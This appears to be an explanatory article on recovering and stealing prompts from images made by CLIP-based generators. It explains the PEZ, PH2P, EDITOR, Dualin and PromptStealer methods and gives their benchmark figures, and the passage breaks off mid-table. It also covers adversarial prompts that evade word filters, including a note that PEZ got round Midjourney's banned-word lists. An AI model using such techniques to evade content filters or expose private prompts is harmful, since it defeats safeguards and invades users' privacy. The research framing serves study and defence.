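# Recovered and adversarial prompts for CLIP: privacy and security in text-to-image systems

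## CLIP, prompts and image generators

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 brought these programs to a wide public in 2022. Many generators process the prompt with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for text and one for images, trained to represent matching texts and images with similar vectors, called embeddings.

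Because CLIP places texts and images in one space, anyone who has an image can search for texts that lie close to it. Prompt inversion is the search for a text that would lead a generator to produce something like a given image, called the target image. Many people do this only to get more pictures in a style they like. The same search can also reveal roughly what a stranger typed, or copy a prompt that its author keeps private or sells, which is called prompt stealing. A related search finds odd-looking strings that get past a word filter. How well these searches work depends on what information CLIP preserves from a text and how the generator uses that information.

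### How CLIP scores a text against an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Their first design predicted the exact words that accompany an image, but it learned slowly because those words vary so much. They then switched to predicting only which whole text goes with which image. In a comparison using a simple text model, this made learning about four times as efficient. For prompt recovery, this means that a text's embedding must hold enough information to tell the right caption from the wrong ones, but the training doesn't force it to keep the caption's wording.

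The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from -1 to 1. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (3, 4), and three candidate texts have these:

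- "a dog on a beach": (4, 3)
- "a wolf in the snow": (0, 5)
- "a bowl of soup": (4, -3)

All four vectors have length 5, so each sum of products is divided by 25. The dog text scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, the wolf text (0 + 20)/25 = 0.80, and the soup text (12 - 12)/25 = 0.

Training turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each one by a temperature, which starts at 0.07, then taking the exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates. In the example, the dog text gets about 91 per cent, the wolf text 9 per cent and the soup text about one in a million. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the right text for each image and the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained over a billion wrong combinations. Training also adjusts the temperature, but not below 0.01, where dividing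 by it multiplies similarities by 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes one text about 150 times as probable as another. This is one reason not to read a cosine similarity as a percentage of likeness.

### Tokens, hard prompts and soft prompts

CLIP's text network works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 lower-case entries. Common words are single tokens, rarer words are split into fragments, and the vocabulary also covers punctuation and emoji. Radford and colleagues give 76 tokens as the maximum length. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion has 77 positions, two of them for markers at the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the user's prompt. The standard encoder drops any tokens beyond that. To compare a text with an image, CLIP uses only the vector that the text network's last layer computes at the end marker.

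A hard prompt is a sequence of real vocabulary tokens, so anyone can type it into any system that accepts text. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that an optimiser has adjusted and that match no words. Only someone who can feed vectors directly into the model can use it, and it works only with the model it was optimised for, because other models' embeddings differ in size and layout.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared hard and soft prompts in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. They optimised eight tokens of each kind against CLIP, using their algorithm PEZ for the hard prompts, and generated images from the results with Stable Diffusion. They then scored the images' similarity to the targets with a larger CLIP model that was not used in the optimisation. On images from LAION, a huge collection of web images, hard prompts averaged 0.697 and soft prompts 0.408, even though Stable Diffusion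 had the same text encoder as the CLIP model used in the optimisation. Soft prompts probably did worse because their vectors can move to regions that no text maps to, and Stable Diffusion's training included no such inputs.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). One network compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A second network, the denoiser, learns to predict the random noise that trainers add to latents. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each of a few dozen steps, it uses the denoiser to estimate the remaining noise and subtracts part of that estimate.

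The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each location in the latent yields a query vector Q, and each token embedding yields a key K and a value V. The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where softmax converts scores into probabilities, as in CLIP's training, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location therefore receives an average of the token values, weighted by how well each token's key matches the location's query. For example, a patch that is turning into sky can draw mostly on the token "sky".

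Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into embeddings, together with the denoiser. According to Hugging Face's model card *stable diffusion v1 4*, Stable Diffusion instead uses the text encoder of an existing CLIP model, ViT-L/14, whose weights stayed fixed while the denoiser trained. Anyone can therefore download that CLIP model and compute exactly the embeddings that guide the generator.

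Two texts with the same CLIP score can still give the denoiser quite different inputs. Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1* page specifies that the denoiser uses the non-pooled embeddings, which are the vectors at all 77 token positions (77 by 768 numbers), whereas the cosine similarity with an image depends only on the end marker's vector. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image model itself does much of the work of combining words into a scene.

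At each step the denoiser makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, as *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) lays out for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The program combines them as

estimate = empty + s × (prompt - empty),

where s is the guidance scale. Wen and colleagues set it to 9, which multiplies the prompt's influence on every step by nine.

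### What people type

*Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes what ordinary prompts contain. The researchers collected 250,000 images with their prompts from Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, and kept 61,467 pairs after removing duplicates and unusable entries. They divided each prompt into a subject, which names what the picture shows, and modifiers, which set the style, medium, artist or quality. In one of their examples the subject is "cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest" and the modifiers include "diffuse lighting" and "fantasy".

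The average prompt is 237 characters long, of which the subject takes up 56. The rest is modifiers, about 11 per prompt. At roughly four characters per token, such a prompt uses about 60 of the 75 available tokens. Modifiers also visibly change the image. When Shen and colleagues removed them from a prompt for a treasure chest, Stable Diffusion drew a plain chest without the ornate style of the original.

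The collection contains 77,616 different modifiers, of which only 1,109 occur more than 100 times. "Artstation", the name of a site where artists show their work, appears 46,357 times, "highly detailed" 26,818 times, and the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski 11,552 times. Artists' names make up about 14 per cent of the modifiers in a prompt, and 75 per cent fall into a mixed category that includes general boosters such as "8k" and "sharp focus". A short list of modifiers covers most of what people write, which makes prompts easier to guess.

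Two features of the study limit how far these figures generalize. Shen and colleagues split prompts at the commas and counted the first piece as the subject, so if a subject contains a comma, the part after it is counted as modifiers. They also built the collection from a gallery that draws on a public Discord server, sampling 5,000 prompts and fetching the 50 most similar ones for each. This favours enthusiasts who publicly try many variants of one idea, while people who prompt in private may write quite differently.

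### Why an image does not fix its prompt

One prompt can produce many images because generation starts from random noise, which depends on a number called the seed. Wen and colleagues got varied images from each of their recovered prompts by changing the seed. The target image is therefore one of many that the original prompt could have produced, and some details of its composition come from the noise, not the prompt.

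Some differences between prompts never reach the denoiser. The tokeniser converts text to lower case, and the standard setup drops everything past the 75th token. Two prompts that differ only in these respects produce the same picture from the same seed, so no method can recover the difference from the image. Other differences, such as "4k" in place of "8k", reach the denoiser but probably change little that anyone would notice. A prompt may also name something that never appears in the picture.

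Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) point out in *PROVE* that the main noun dominates CLIP's similarity score, that adding specific detail to a text can lower the score, and that models like CLIP treat a sentence much like a bag of words for counts and spatial order. A search guided by CLIP alone therefore has little basis for choosing between "two cats to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the left of two cats".

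### Three aims

When someone wants to learn the words another person typed, success depends on how closely the recovered text matches the subject, names and revealing details of the original. If the prompt included a private individual's name and the recovered text contains only "a woman in a garden", the attempt has missed the detail that mattered, even if the two texts produce nearly identical images.

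Finding any text that recreates the image is a looser goal than recovering the original prompt. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, Wen and colleagues found a prompt in which "milkyway" and "campfire" appear among strings that are not words. Stable Diffusion made similar pictures from it, but the prompt would be poor evidence of what anybody had written. Someone who copies a prompt instead of buying it has a goal between these two, because buyers typically swap in a new subject and keep the style. The text must recreate the image and also separate cleanly into subject and modifiers.

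Researchers often treat these goals as one. Mallick and colleagues note that the literature uses "prompt inversion" and "prompt stealing" for the same task, in which the objective is to reproduce the target image. A high score in a paper on prompt stealing may therefore not be evidence that the method recovered the original prompt's words.

Unlike prompt recovery, getting past a filter may not involve anyone else's image. An attacker uses optimisation to find an adversarial prompt, an often unreadable text that a model treats as equivalent to a chosen image or concept but that the filter fails to recognise. Nonsense makes a recovered prompt a poor record of someone's words, but it helps an adversarial prompt evade the filter, because a list of banned words cannot contain every meaningless string.

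The aims also require different levels of access. A white-box method uses a model's internals, while a black-box method uses only its outputs, or sometimes only the target image. If a company's generator uses a frozen, public CLIP model as its text encoder, a person who has never used the generator can still run a white-box search on that encoder.

### Which generators still use CLIP

The older open image generators are built around CLIP. *oboro* (2025), a report on a small image generator, lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as examples. SDXL has two CLIP encoders. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) added the second in *SDXL*, and *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies it as ViT-bigG from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

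Image generators released in 2024, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1, combined CLIP with T5, a Google language model trained on text alone. According to *oboro*, CLIP is good at concepts, while T5 is good at syntax, spatial relations and lettering inside the picture. HiDream-I1, a 17-billion-parameter open model from 2025, also combines several encoders.

Since then the leading open image generators have switched to language models as text encoders, usually ones that also accept images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, says Qwen2.5-VL was chosen because its language and visual representations are already aligned, it remains a strong language model, and it accepts images, which allows image editing. In the editing version, according to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), the prompt and the source image pass through Qwen2.5-VL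 once, and the vectors of its last layer go to the denoiser. Zhao (2026) reports in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* that the successor uses Qwen3-VL. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement describes an image model coupled with a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* likewise lists a Mistral 3 model as the text encoder. For the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, the hosting company Vercel lists an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its page *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B*. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announcement, on the newest open FLUX model, released in October 2026, does not name the text encoder and leaves it out of the parameter count.

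CLIP can still help as a text encoder for image generators. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical generators with different text encoders, and Google's T5Gemma models beat both a modern CLIP variant and several Qwen models overall. Adding the CLIP variant to T5Gemma-2B raised the score on DPG-Bench, which tests how faithfully images follow long prompts, from 84.66 to 85.72. But they also found that one strong encoder with a larger adapter, the small network that passes text features to the denoiser, can do better than several encoders together, and they built their own model on T5Gemma-2B.

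The change affects prompt recovery in several ways. When a hard prompt found with CLIP is used in a generator without CLIP, its ordinary words will keep their meaning, but there is no reason to expect its nonsense strings to work on an encoder with a different vocabulary. The 77-token limit no longer applies either, and one of the test prompts that Zeng and colleagues used is 170 words long. The text that reaches a current generator may also not be what the user wrote. Zeng and colleagues had a language model rewrite short prompts into longer ones before generation, and Black Forest Labs offers similar "prompt upsampling" with FLUX 3 Image Klein. Even a perfect recovery from such an image would return the rewritten prompt, not the user's original.

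## Finding a prompt by optimising against CLIP

Testing every possible hard prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 3 × 10³⁷ different prompts of eight tokens. Neural networks also have far too many possible settings to test, so engineers train them using the gradient, which gives how fast the loss (a measure of error) rises as each adjustable number increases. Training shifts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Tokens cannot be shifted slightly, because the vocabulary has no entry a small distance from "campfire", for example.

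Wen and colleagues avoided this problem with PEZ, an algorithm that keeps two versions of the prompt, one made of real tokens and the other of freely adjustable vectors, like a soft prompt. The vectors serve only as working storage for the search.

### The steps of PEZ

CLIP's text encoder first looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, the token embedding, for every vocabulary entry. PEZ adjusts vectors of this kind. The encoder's final output is an embedding of the whole text, which CLIP compares with the image.

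For a target image x and a prompt P, written as a list of token embeddings, the loss is

L(P, x) = 1 - S(f(P), g(x)),

where f is CLIP's text encoder, g is its image encoder and S is the cosine similarity. The loss is 0 if the two embeddings point exactly the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. CLIP's weights stay fixed, and the search goes like this:

1. Pick some tokens at random and copy their embeddings into P.
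2. Replace each vector in P with the nearest token embedding in the table. This operation, called projection, yields P′, a prompt made of real tokens.
3. Compute the loss for P′, and the gradient of the loss at P′.
4. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a step size (the learning rate), from P. The update goes to the continuous copy P, not to P′.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then project P once more and output the tokens.

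PEZ takes the gradient at P′ because the text encoder is a complicated function, so the direction that lowers the loss at a point between tokens may be wrong at the tokens themselves. Wen and colleagues mention earlier work on language models in which people fully trained a soft prompt before rounding it to the nearest tokens, which badly hurt its performance.

PEZ applies the update to the continuous prompt P so that small changes can add up. A single step is often too short to reach a different token, so rounding P after each step would often discard the change. The idea comes from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as -1 and 1, where keeping a continuous copy of the weights during training improved accuracy.

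### A worked example

A prompt of one token and embeddings of two numbers are enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose the target image has the embedding (1, 0) and the vocabulary has four tokens:

- campfire (0.8, 0.6)
- snow (-0.6, 0.8)
- night (0.96, -0.28)
- cat (0, -1)

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the text encoder leaves the token's embedding unchanged. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity equals the dot product, and the loss is 1 minus the token's first number. The loss is 1.6 for snow, 1 for cat, 0.2 for campfire and 0.04 for night. Its gradient is (-1, 0) at every token, so with a step size of 0.5, each update adds 0.5 to the first number of the continuous copy. The search starts at snow.

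| Updates made | Continuous copy | Nearest token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (-0.6, 0.8) | snow | 1.6 |
| 1 | (-0.1, 0.8) | snow | 1.6 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.8) | campfire | 0.2 |
| 10 | (4.4, 0.8) | campfire and night tie | 0.2 or 0.04 |
| 11 | (4.9, 0.8) | night | 0.04 |

The first update moves the copy, but snow is still the nearest token, so the prompt doesn't change. The second update brings the copy closer to campfire (squared distance 0.20) than to snow (1.00), and the prompt changes to campfire. It stays there as the copy drifts to the right. From the eleventh update on, the prompt is night, the best token in the vocabulary.

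A method that rounds after every step stays at snow when the step is small. It moves to (-0.1, 0.8), rounds back to snow, and repeats this forever. A step above about 0.71 takes it from snow to campfire, but it needs a step of more than 2.5 to get from campfire to night. Its result therefore depends on happening to choose a suitable step size, while PEZ reaches night with a small step, though it takes longer.

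The example is simpler than CLIP because its gradient is the same everywhere, so a soft prompt rounded only at the end would also arrive at "night". With the real encoder, the gradient changes from prompt to prompt, and the search can find a good prompt and then move away from it. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a version of PEZ that keeps the best-scoring prompt found during the search. That version also uses a different loss. It adds a few tokens to an existing prompt and scores them with a classifier that takes the denoiser's internal vectors as input. The rest of the method stays the same, because PEZ works with any loss that has a gradient.

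### What eight tokens achieve

Wen and colleagues drew 100 images at random from each of LAION, MS COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica (AI-generated pictures). They ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image against an OpenCLIP model, then generated pictures from the recovered prompts with Stable Diffusion 2, which uses that model's text encoder. The scores below are similarities between the generated pictures and the targets, computed with the larger, separate CLIP model. The search needed only one workstation graphics card and never runs the image generator.

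Two rival methods, AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt, also follow gradients but round after every step. CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool, adds stock phrases to an automatic caption until the prompt reaches CLIP's length limit.

| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
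| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, best of five starts | 8 | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
| PEZ, tokens from the stock phrases only | 8 | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 16 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.491 | 0.671 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

On LAION, PEZ scores within 0.01 of CLIP Interrogator with about a tenth of the tokens. It does better on celebrity portraits, probably because CLIP Interrogator's stock phrases include few words about real faces. It does clearly worse on Lexica, where the pictures come from the kind of prompt those phrases imitate. Restricting PEZ to the stock phrases closes over half of that gap. The comparison at eight tokens probably makes PEZ look better than it is, since cutting CLIP Interrogator's output that short leaves little more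 than the opening of a caption.

PEZ leads the other gradient methods by only 0.006 to 0.009 on LAION, MS COCO and Lexica. That is larger than the variation between runs, about 0.001 to 0.005, but it is hardly a reason to switch. Reliability is a better one. When Wen and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 100, PEZ worked across nearly the whole range, while AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt did about as badly as a random prompt at low rates. As the worked example shows, this is because rounding undoes each change when the steps are short.

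The prompts mix ordinary words with apparent nonsense. For a picture of a surfer inside a wave, PEZ produced "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest". Wen and colleagues found that they could remove "assaulted" and "nbappinterest" without harming the generated picture. Removing "regrann", which is not a dictionary word and has no obvious link to surfing, could add a second person or a broken surfboard.

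Although Lexica also supplies the prompt that produced each picture, the scores above compare only images.

### Styles, mixtures and shorter prompts

With small changes, PEZ can also search for a single prompt that fits several pictures in one style. A user can then insert that prompt into a phrase such as "a tiger in the style of" to apply the style to a new subject. This makes it convenient to reuse another person's style without recovering the exact wording of the original prompt. Users can also join prompts for two unrelated pictures. When Wen and colleagues joined a prompt for painted horses on a beach to one for a forest at sunset, the generator drew a scene with elements of both.

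In a variant called prompt distillation, the target is a text. The loss becomes 1 - S(f(P_target), f(P)), and PEZ searches for a shorter prompt whose embedding is close to that of a long one. Wen and colleagues shortened prompts to half, three tenths and one tenth of their length, and found that even three or four tokens could produce pictures very similar in concept to the original. This makes exact recovery difficult, because a short text and a long one can be close together in CLIP's space, and a search that uses only the embedding has little basis for choosing the long one.

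PEZ can match a text's embedding without using its words, so it can also get round lists of banned words. Wen and colleagues tried this on Midjourney.

### Why long prompts and soft prompts carry over badly

Longer prompts lower PEZ's loss but do not always produce better images. When Wen and colleagues tried prompts of 4 to 64 tokens, the loss fell steadily with length, but the similarity between generated and target images peaked at 16 tokens and then declined.

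They attribute this to overfitting, which happens when a search adapts to peculiarities of its scoring model that have nothing to do with the task. Eight tokens are enough for PEZ to capture the main contents of a picture. After that, more tokens can lower the loss only by exploiting fine details of how one CLIP model computes its embeddings. The extra tokens probably also make the generated image worse. The denoiser reads the vectors at every position, so a token that moves the end marker's vector in the right direction may still put something unwanted in the picture.

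Soft prompts have the same problem more severely. A choice of eight tokens from 49,152 carries about 125 bits, but eight free vectors contain thousands of numbers, and the search can adjust each one to raise the CLIP score. A soft prompt can therefore match the image closely in CLIP, but its vectors can also drift to regions that no text maps to, where Stable Diffusion produces poor images.

Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off with language models. They optimised prompts that make GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, sort film reviews into positive and negative. A soft prompt reached 93 per cent accuracy and a PEZ prompt 88 per cent. But because the PEZ prompt was text, they could also use it with other models. On Meta's OPT-6.7B, it raised accuracy from 59 per cent, with only a fixed template, to 72 per cent. Adding a small penalty for unnatural language to the loss made prompts transfer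 slightly better, on average, to each of the four larger models they tried. More readable prompts seem to transfer better, and several later methods for images aim for both readability and transfer.

### Optimising through the image generator

PEZ finds text that CLIP matches to the image. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) presents PH2P, an algorithm that searches more directly for text that would make the generator produce the image. PH2P does not need CLIP's image encoder.

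PH2P borrows the loss that trained the generator. It compresses the target image into a latent x, adds a known amount of random noise ε, and has the denoiser estimate that noise with the candidate prompt as its guide. The loss is the average of

‖ε - ε_θ(x_t, t, f(P))‖²,

where ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate, x_t is the noisy latent and t is the timestep, which is higher the more noise there is. If the prompt describes the picture well, it helps the denoiser and the error is smaller.

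The main difficulty is choosing the timesteps. Mahajan and colleagues generated a picture from "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney" and compared the loss for that prompt with the loss for "Two dogs playing". The two were almost equal up to about timestep 400 and differed clearly only at higher noise. At low noise, the denoiser can predict the noise from the picture alone, so the text hardly matters. PH2P therefore samples timesteps from 500 upwards, which gives larger gradients that vary less between steps. Like PEZ, it computes gradients at real tokens and updates a continuous copy, but it uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients to choose better steps.

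Mahajan and colleagues tested 500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. On MS COCO, pictures generated from PH2P's prompts had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to the targets, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. Replacing L-BFGS with Adam, a standard optimiser, lowered PH2P's score to 0.65, and using all timesteps lowered it to 0.72. Optimising through the generator therefore outperformed PEZ only when PH2P used both L-BFGS and a subset of timesteps.

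PH2P's prompts have fewer stray symbols than PEZ's, but they are still lists of words. For a picture of a surfer, PH2P returned "toby enjoying rough navigate surfing surf wave implications". The method is also slow, because every step sends gradients back through the denoiser and then through the text encoder. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later measured about three minutes per image for PEZ and almost ten hours for PH2P.

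### From optimised vectors back to sentences

*EDITOR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also optimises through the generator, but without projecting onto tokens. An image-captioning model writes an initial description of the target, and the text encoder converts it into the vectors that the denoiser receives. The program then adjusts those vectors directly, holding the starting noise fixed, to bring the generated picture closer to the target. Finally, a separate network translates the adjusted vectors back into text.

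The translator is a language model that Li and colleagues trained to recover texts from their embeddings. It writes a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the vectors it was given, and revises the text over several rounds. On 2,500 MS COCO captions, the recovered texts had a BERTScore of 0.969 out of a maximum of 1. BERTScore compares two texts by the similarity of their words' vectors in a language model. Those captions were ordinary sentences, but the adjusted vectors need not correspond to any sentence, so this last stage has to lose some of what the optimisation gained.

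On 100 images from each of three collections, EDITOR's pictures matched the targets as well as PH2P's or slightly better: 0.796 against 0.789 on MS COCO, 0.826 for both on LAION, and 0.776 against 0.755 on Flickr photographs. The prompts differed much more in readability, which Li and colleagues measured by perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. On MS COCO it was 81 for EDITOR, 8,838 for PEZ and 11,079 for PH2P. By this measure, PH2P's prompts are no more natural than PEZ's.

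Most of EDITOR's readability comes from starting with a caption and from its translator. When Li and colleagues also started PEZ from a caption, its perplexity fell from 15,663 to 2,953, but its image score did not improve (0.714 before, 0.713 after) because the search again replaced the caption's words with odd tokens. Without a caption, EDITOR's image score fell from 0.784 to 0.658. On Flickr, optimisation did improve on a plain caption, with EDITOR scoring 0.776 and the best of five captioning models 0.742.

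EDITOR is limited as a way to recover what somebody typed. Li and colleagues trained the translator on texts from a web-search collection, cut to at most 32 tokens. The average Lexica prompt is about twice that length and consists mostly of modifiers that are rare in ordinary prose. Their tests also used captions of existing pictures as reference texts, so a BERTScore of 0.908 on MS COCO shows that EDITOR writes good descriptions, but not whether it can recover prompts.

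### Searching without gradients

Rounding causes problems for every method that searches over continuous vectors. A search can avoid it by working with tokens throughout, swapping one at a time and keeping each swap that helps, but it gets stuck when two tokens are good only together. For example, if the best prompt contains "hot dog" and the current one contains "cold soup", changing one word gives "hot soup" or "cold dog", and both may score worse than "cold soup".

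*STEPS* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimises all the tokens of a prompt jointly. Ideally, the search would use a table with a probability for every possible combination of tokens, updated as it finds prompts that score well. For eight tokens, such a table would need 3 × 10³⁷ entries. STEPS therefore assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that a few much smaller tables, multiplied together, reproduce it closely. In the simplest case there is one list of probabilities per position, 393,216 numbers in all, but the positions are then independent, so the probability of "dog" doesn't depend on whether "hot" comes before it. A somewhat higher rank can store such connections in tables of a manageable size. STEPS also limits the memory used while sampling prompts from the table. Qiu and colleagues report that it produces better pictures than earlier methods, and that its prompts also work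 better on other generators.

*Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) uses a large language model to write the prompt, with CLIP scores against the target image guiding its choice of words. The prompts are readable because a language model writes them, and the method needs no gradients. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it took 16 seconds per image and beat both PH2P and PEZ on image similarity. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on MS COCO, it scored 0.804, against 0.791 for PH2P and 0.725 for PEZ. A plain caption from BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, scored 0.788 in 11 seconds, so PH2P's ten hours are hard to justify for a gain of 0.003.

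More recent methods keep to ordinary language. *PromptEvolver* (2026) uses evolutionary search on whole prompts, repeatedly varying and recombining the best candidates. *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* (2026) aims for prompts in which a user can replace one concept without disturbing the rest. It uses LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of strictly word after word.

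Scores from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers use different generators, CLIP scoring models and image samples. For example, PEZ scores 0.677 on MS COCO in its own paper, 0.72 in Mahajan et al., 0.745 in Li et al. and 0.725 in Liu et al.

### Recovering the noise as well

All the methods so far try to capture the whole picture in the prompt, although part of any generated picture depends on the random noise that generation starts with. Dualin, a method by Liu and colleagues, recovers both the prompt and the noise.

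A vision-language model (Qwen3-VL) describes only the content of the image. CLIP then picks the best-matching tags from lists of media, styles, lighting terms and quality words. A language model (Llama 3) combines the description and tags into candidate prompts, and CLIP selects the one closest to the image. Improvement levels off at around 30 candidates.

Dualin finds the starting noise using DDIM, a sampling procedure that always produces the same image from the same starting noise and prompt. Because each step is a fixed calculation, a program can run the steps approximately in reverse, from the finished image to a starting noise that leads back to it. Dualin does this with an empty prompt, so the noise doesn't depend on the recovered text. The result need not be the noise that the original generator started from. The method also works on ordinary photographs, which no generator made.

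With both parts, the reconstructions are very close. On DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion pictures with their prompts, Dualin reached an image similarity of 0.928 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.806 for Visually Guided Decoding. But the authors' own test of each part on its own shows where the gain comes from:

| What the generator received | Image similarity | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
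|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prompt and noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Recovered prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Recovered noise, with an empty or random prompt | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look according to a neural network's features, and SSIM compares their local structure. Without the noise, Dualin's prompts did no better than those of Visually Guided Decoding, 0.807 against 0.806. A close copy of a picture can come almost entirely from the noise. With the noise but no useful prompt, the generated pictures matched the target's layout and detail better than the complete method's pictures did, and their image similarity was still above the 0.720 that PEZ's prompts achieved.

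Liu and colleagues also report that Dualin's prompts are closer to the target in CLIP's embedding space than those of any rival method, with a similarity of 0.353 on DiffusionDB against 0.297 for Visually Guided Decoding and 0.218 for PEZ. Dualin leads partly because it chooses its final prompt by this same measure. PEZ's low score is odd because PEZ optimises CLIP similarity directly. The most likely explanation is that PEZ was run against a different CLIP model from the one used for scoring, which would be another case of prompts overfitting to the model they were optimised on.

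Separating the prompt from the noise is useful for editing. Liu and colleagues kept the recovered noise and changed a word in the prompt, which replaced a corgi with a pig in the same pose. They support this with a theorem that splits the generated image into the original, an error that does not depend on the prompt, and a shift caused by the prompt. The formula holds for any image and any noise because the added terms cancel, so the evidence that the noise carries only layout and the prompt only meaning comes from the edited pictures, not the theorem.

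Noise recovery also requires a generator whose denoiser the user can run backwards. Someone with only a web form that accepts a prompt but not the starting noise gets the 0.807 version.

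## Recovering a prompt from the image alone

Most people who see a generated picture cannot take gradients through the generator that made it. Midjourney, for example, accepts text and returns pictures, but its networks are private. Black-box methods use public models to build a prompt of ordinary words and phrases from the target image. Several also generate trial pictures, either with the same generator through its normal interface or with a similar open one.

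### Captions and stock phrases

CLIP Interrogator needs only the image and a collection of stock phrases. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, describe its steps:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of the image, which serves as the subject.
2. CLIP computes the image's embedding, and the program compares it with the embeddings of all the stock phrases.
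3. The program ranks the phrases by their cosine similarity to the image.
4. Working down the ranking, it adds a phrase to the caption and keeps it only if the longer text is closer to the image than the shorter one.

The output is the caption followed by the phrases the method kept. It is readable, but those phrases are rarely the ones the author typed. When Shen and colleagues compared the method's prompts with the originals, the modifiers overlapped by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one picture, the method added "looks like alison brie", which was not in the original prompt, and most of the pictures generated from the result resembled that actress. Expanding the list from 7,637 to 77,616 phrases raised the semantic similarity to the original prompts only from 0.51 to 0.52.

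The method probably does badly because CLIP picks the phrases that best describe a picture, while people often type phrases out of habit. For example, "artstation" is the most common modifier on Lexica, but it doesn't correspond to anything visible in a picture. To guess such a word, a program has to account for which words people tend to use for each kind of picture.

### PromptStealer

Shen and colleagues built PromptStealer to learn those habits from examples. They trained it on 80 per cent of their 61,467 Lexica pairs and tested it on the rest. Its two networks both take the target image as input.

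One network generates the subject. Ordinary captioning models are too vague for this. They might describe a celebrity as "a woman" or a terrier as "a dog", and they learned from photographs instead of art. Shen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BLIP, a captioning model, on Lexica images and their subjects.

The other network is a classifier that estimates, for each of 7,672 modifiers, the probability that the prompt contained it. These are the modifiers that occur more than ten times in the collection. The classifier computes a raw score z for each one and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function,

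p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

PromptStealer outputs every modifier with p above 0.6, which means z above about 0.41. The sigmoid scores each modifier separately, so a dozen can pass the threshold together, whereas the softmax in CLIP's training makes the candidates' probabilities sum to 1. PromptStealer then joins the subject and the modifiers into one prompt, without any search or image generation.

| Method | Semantic similarity | Modifier overlap | Image similarity | Human rating (1 to 5) |
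|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| BLIP trained on Lexica | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
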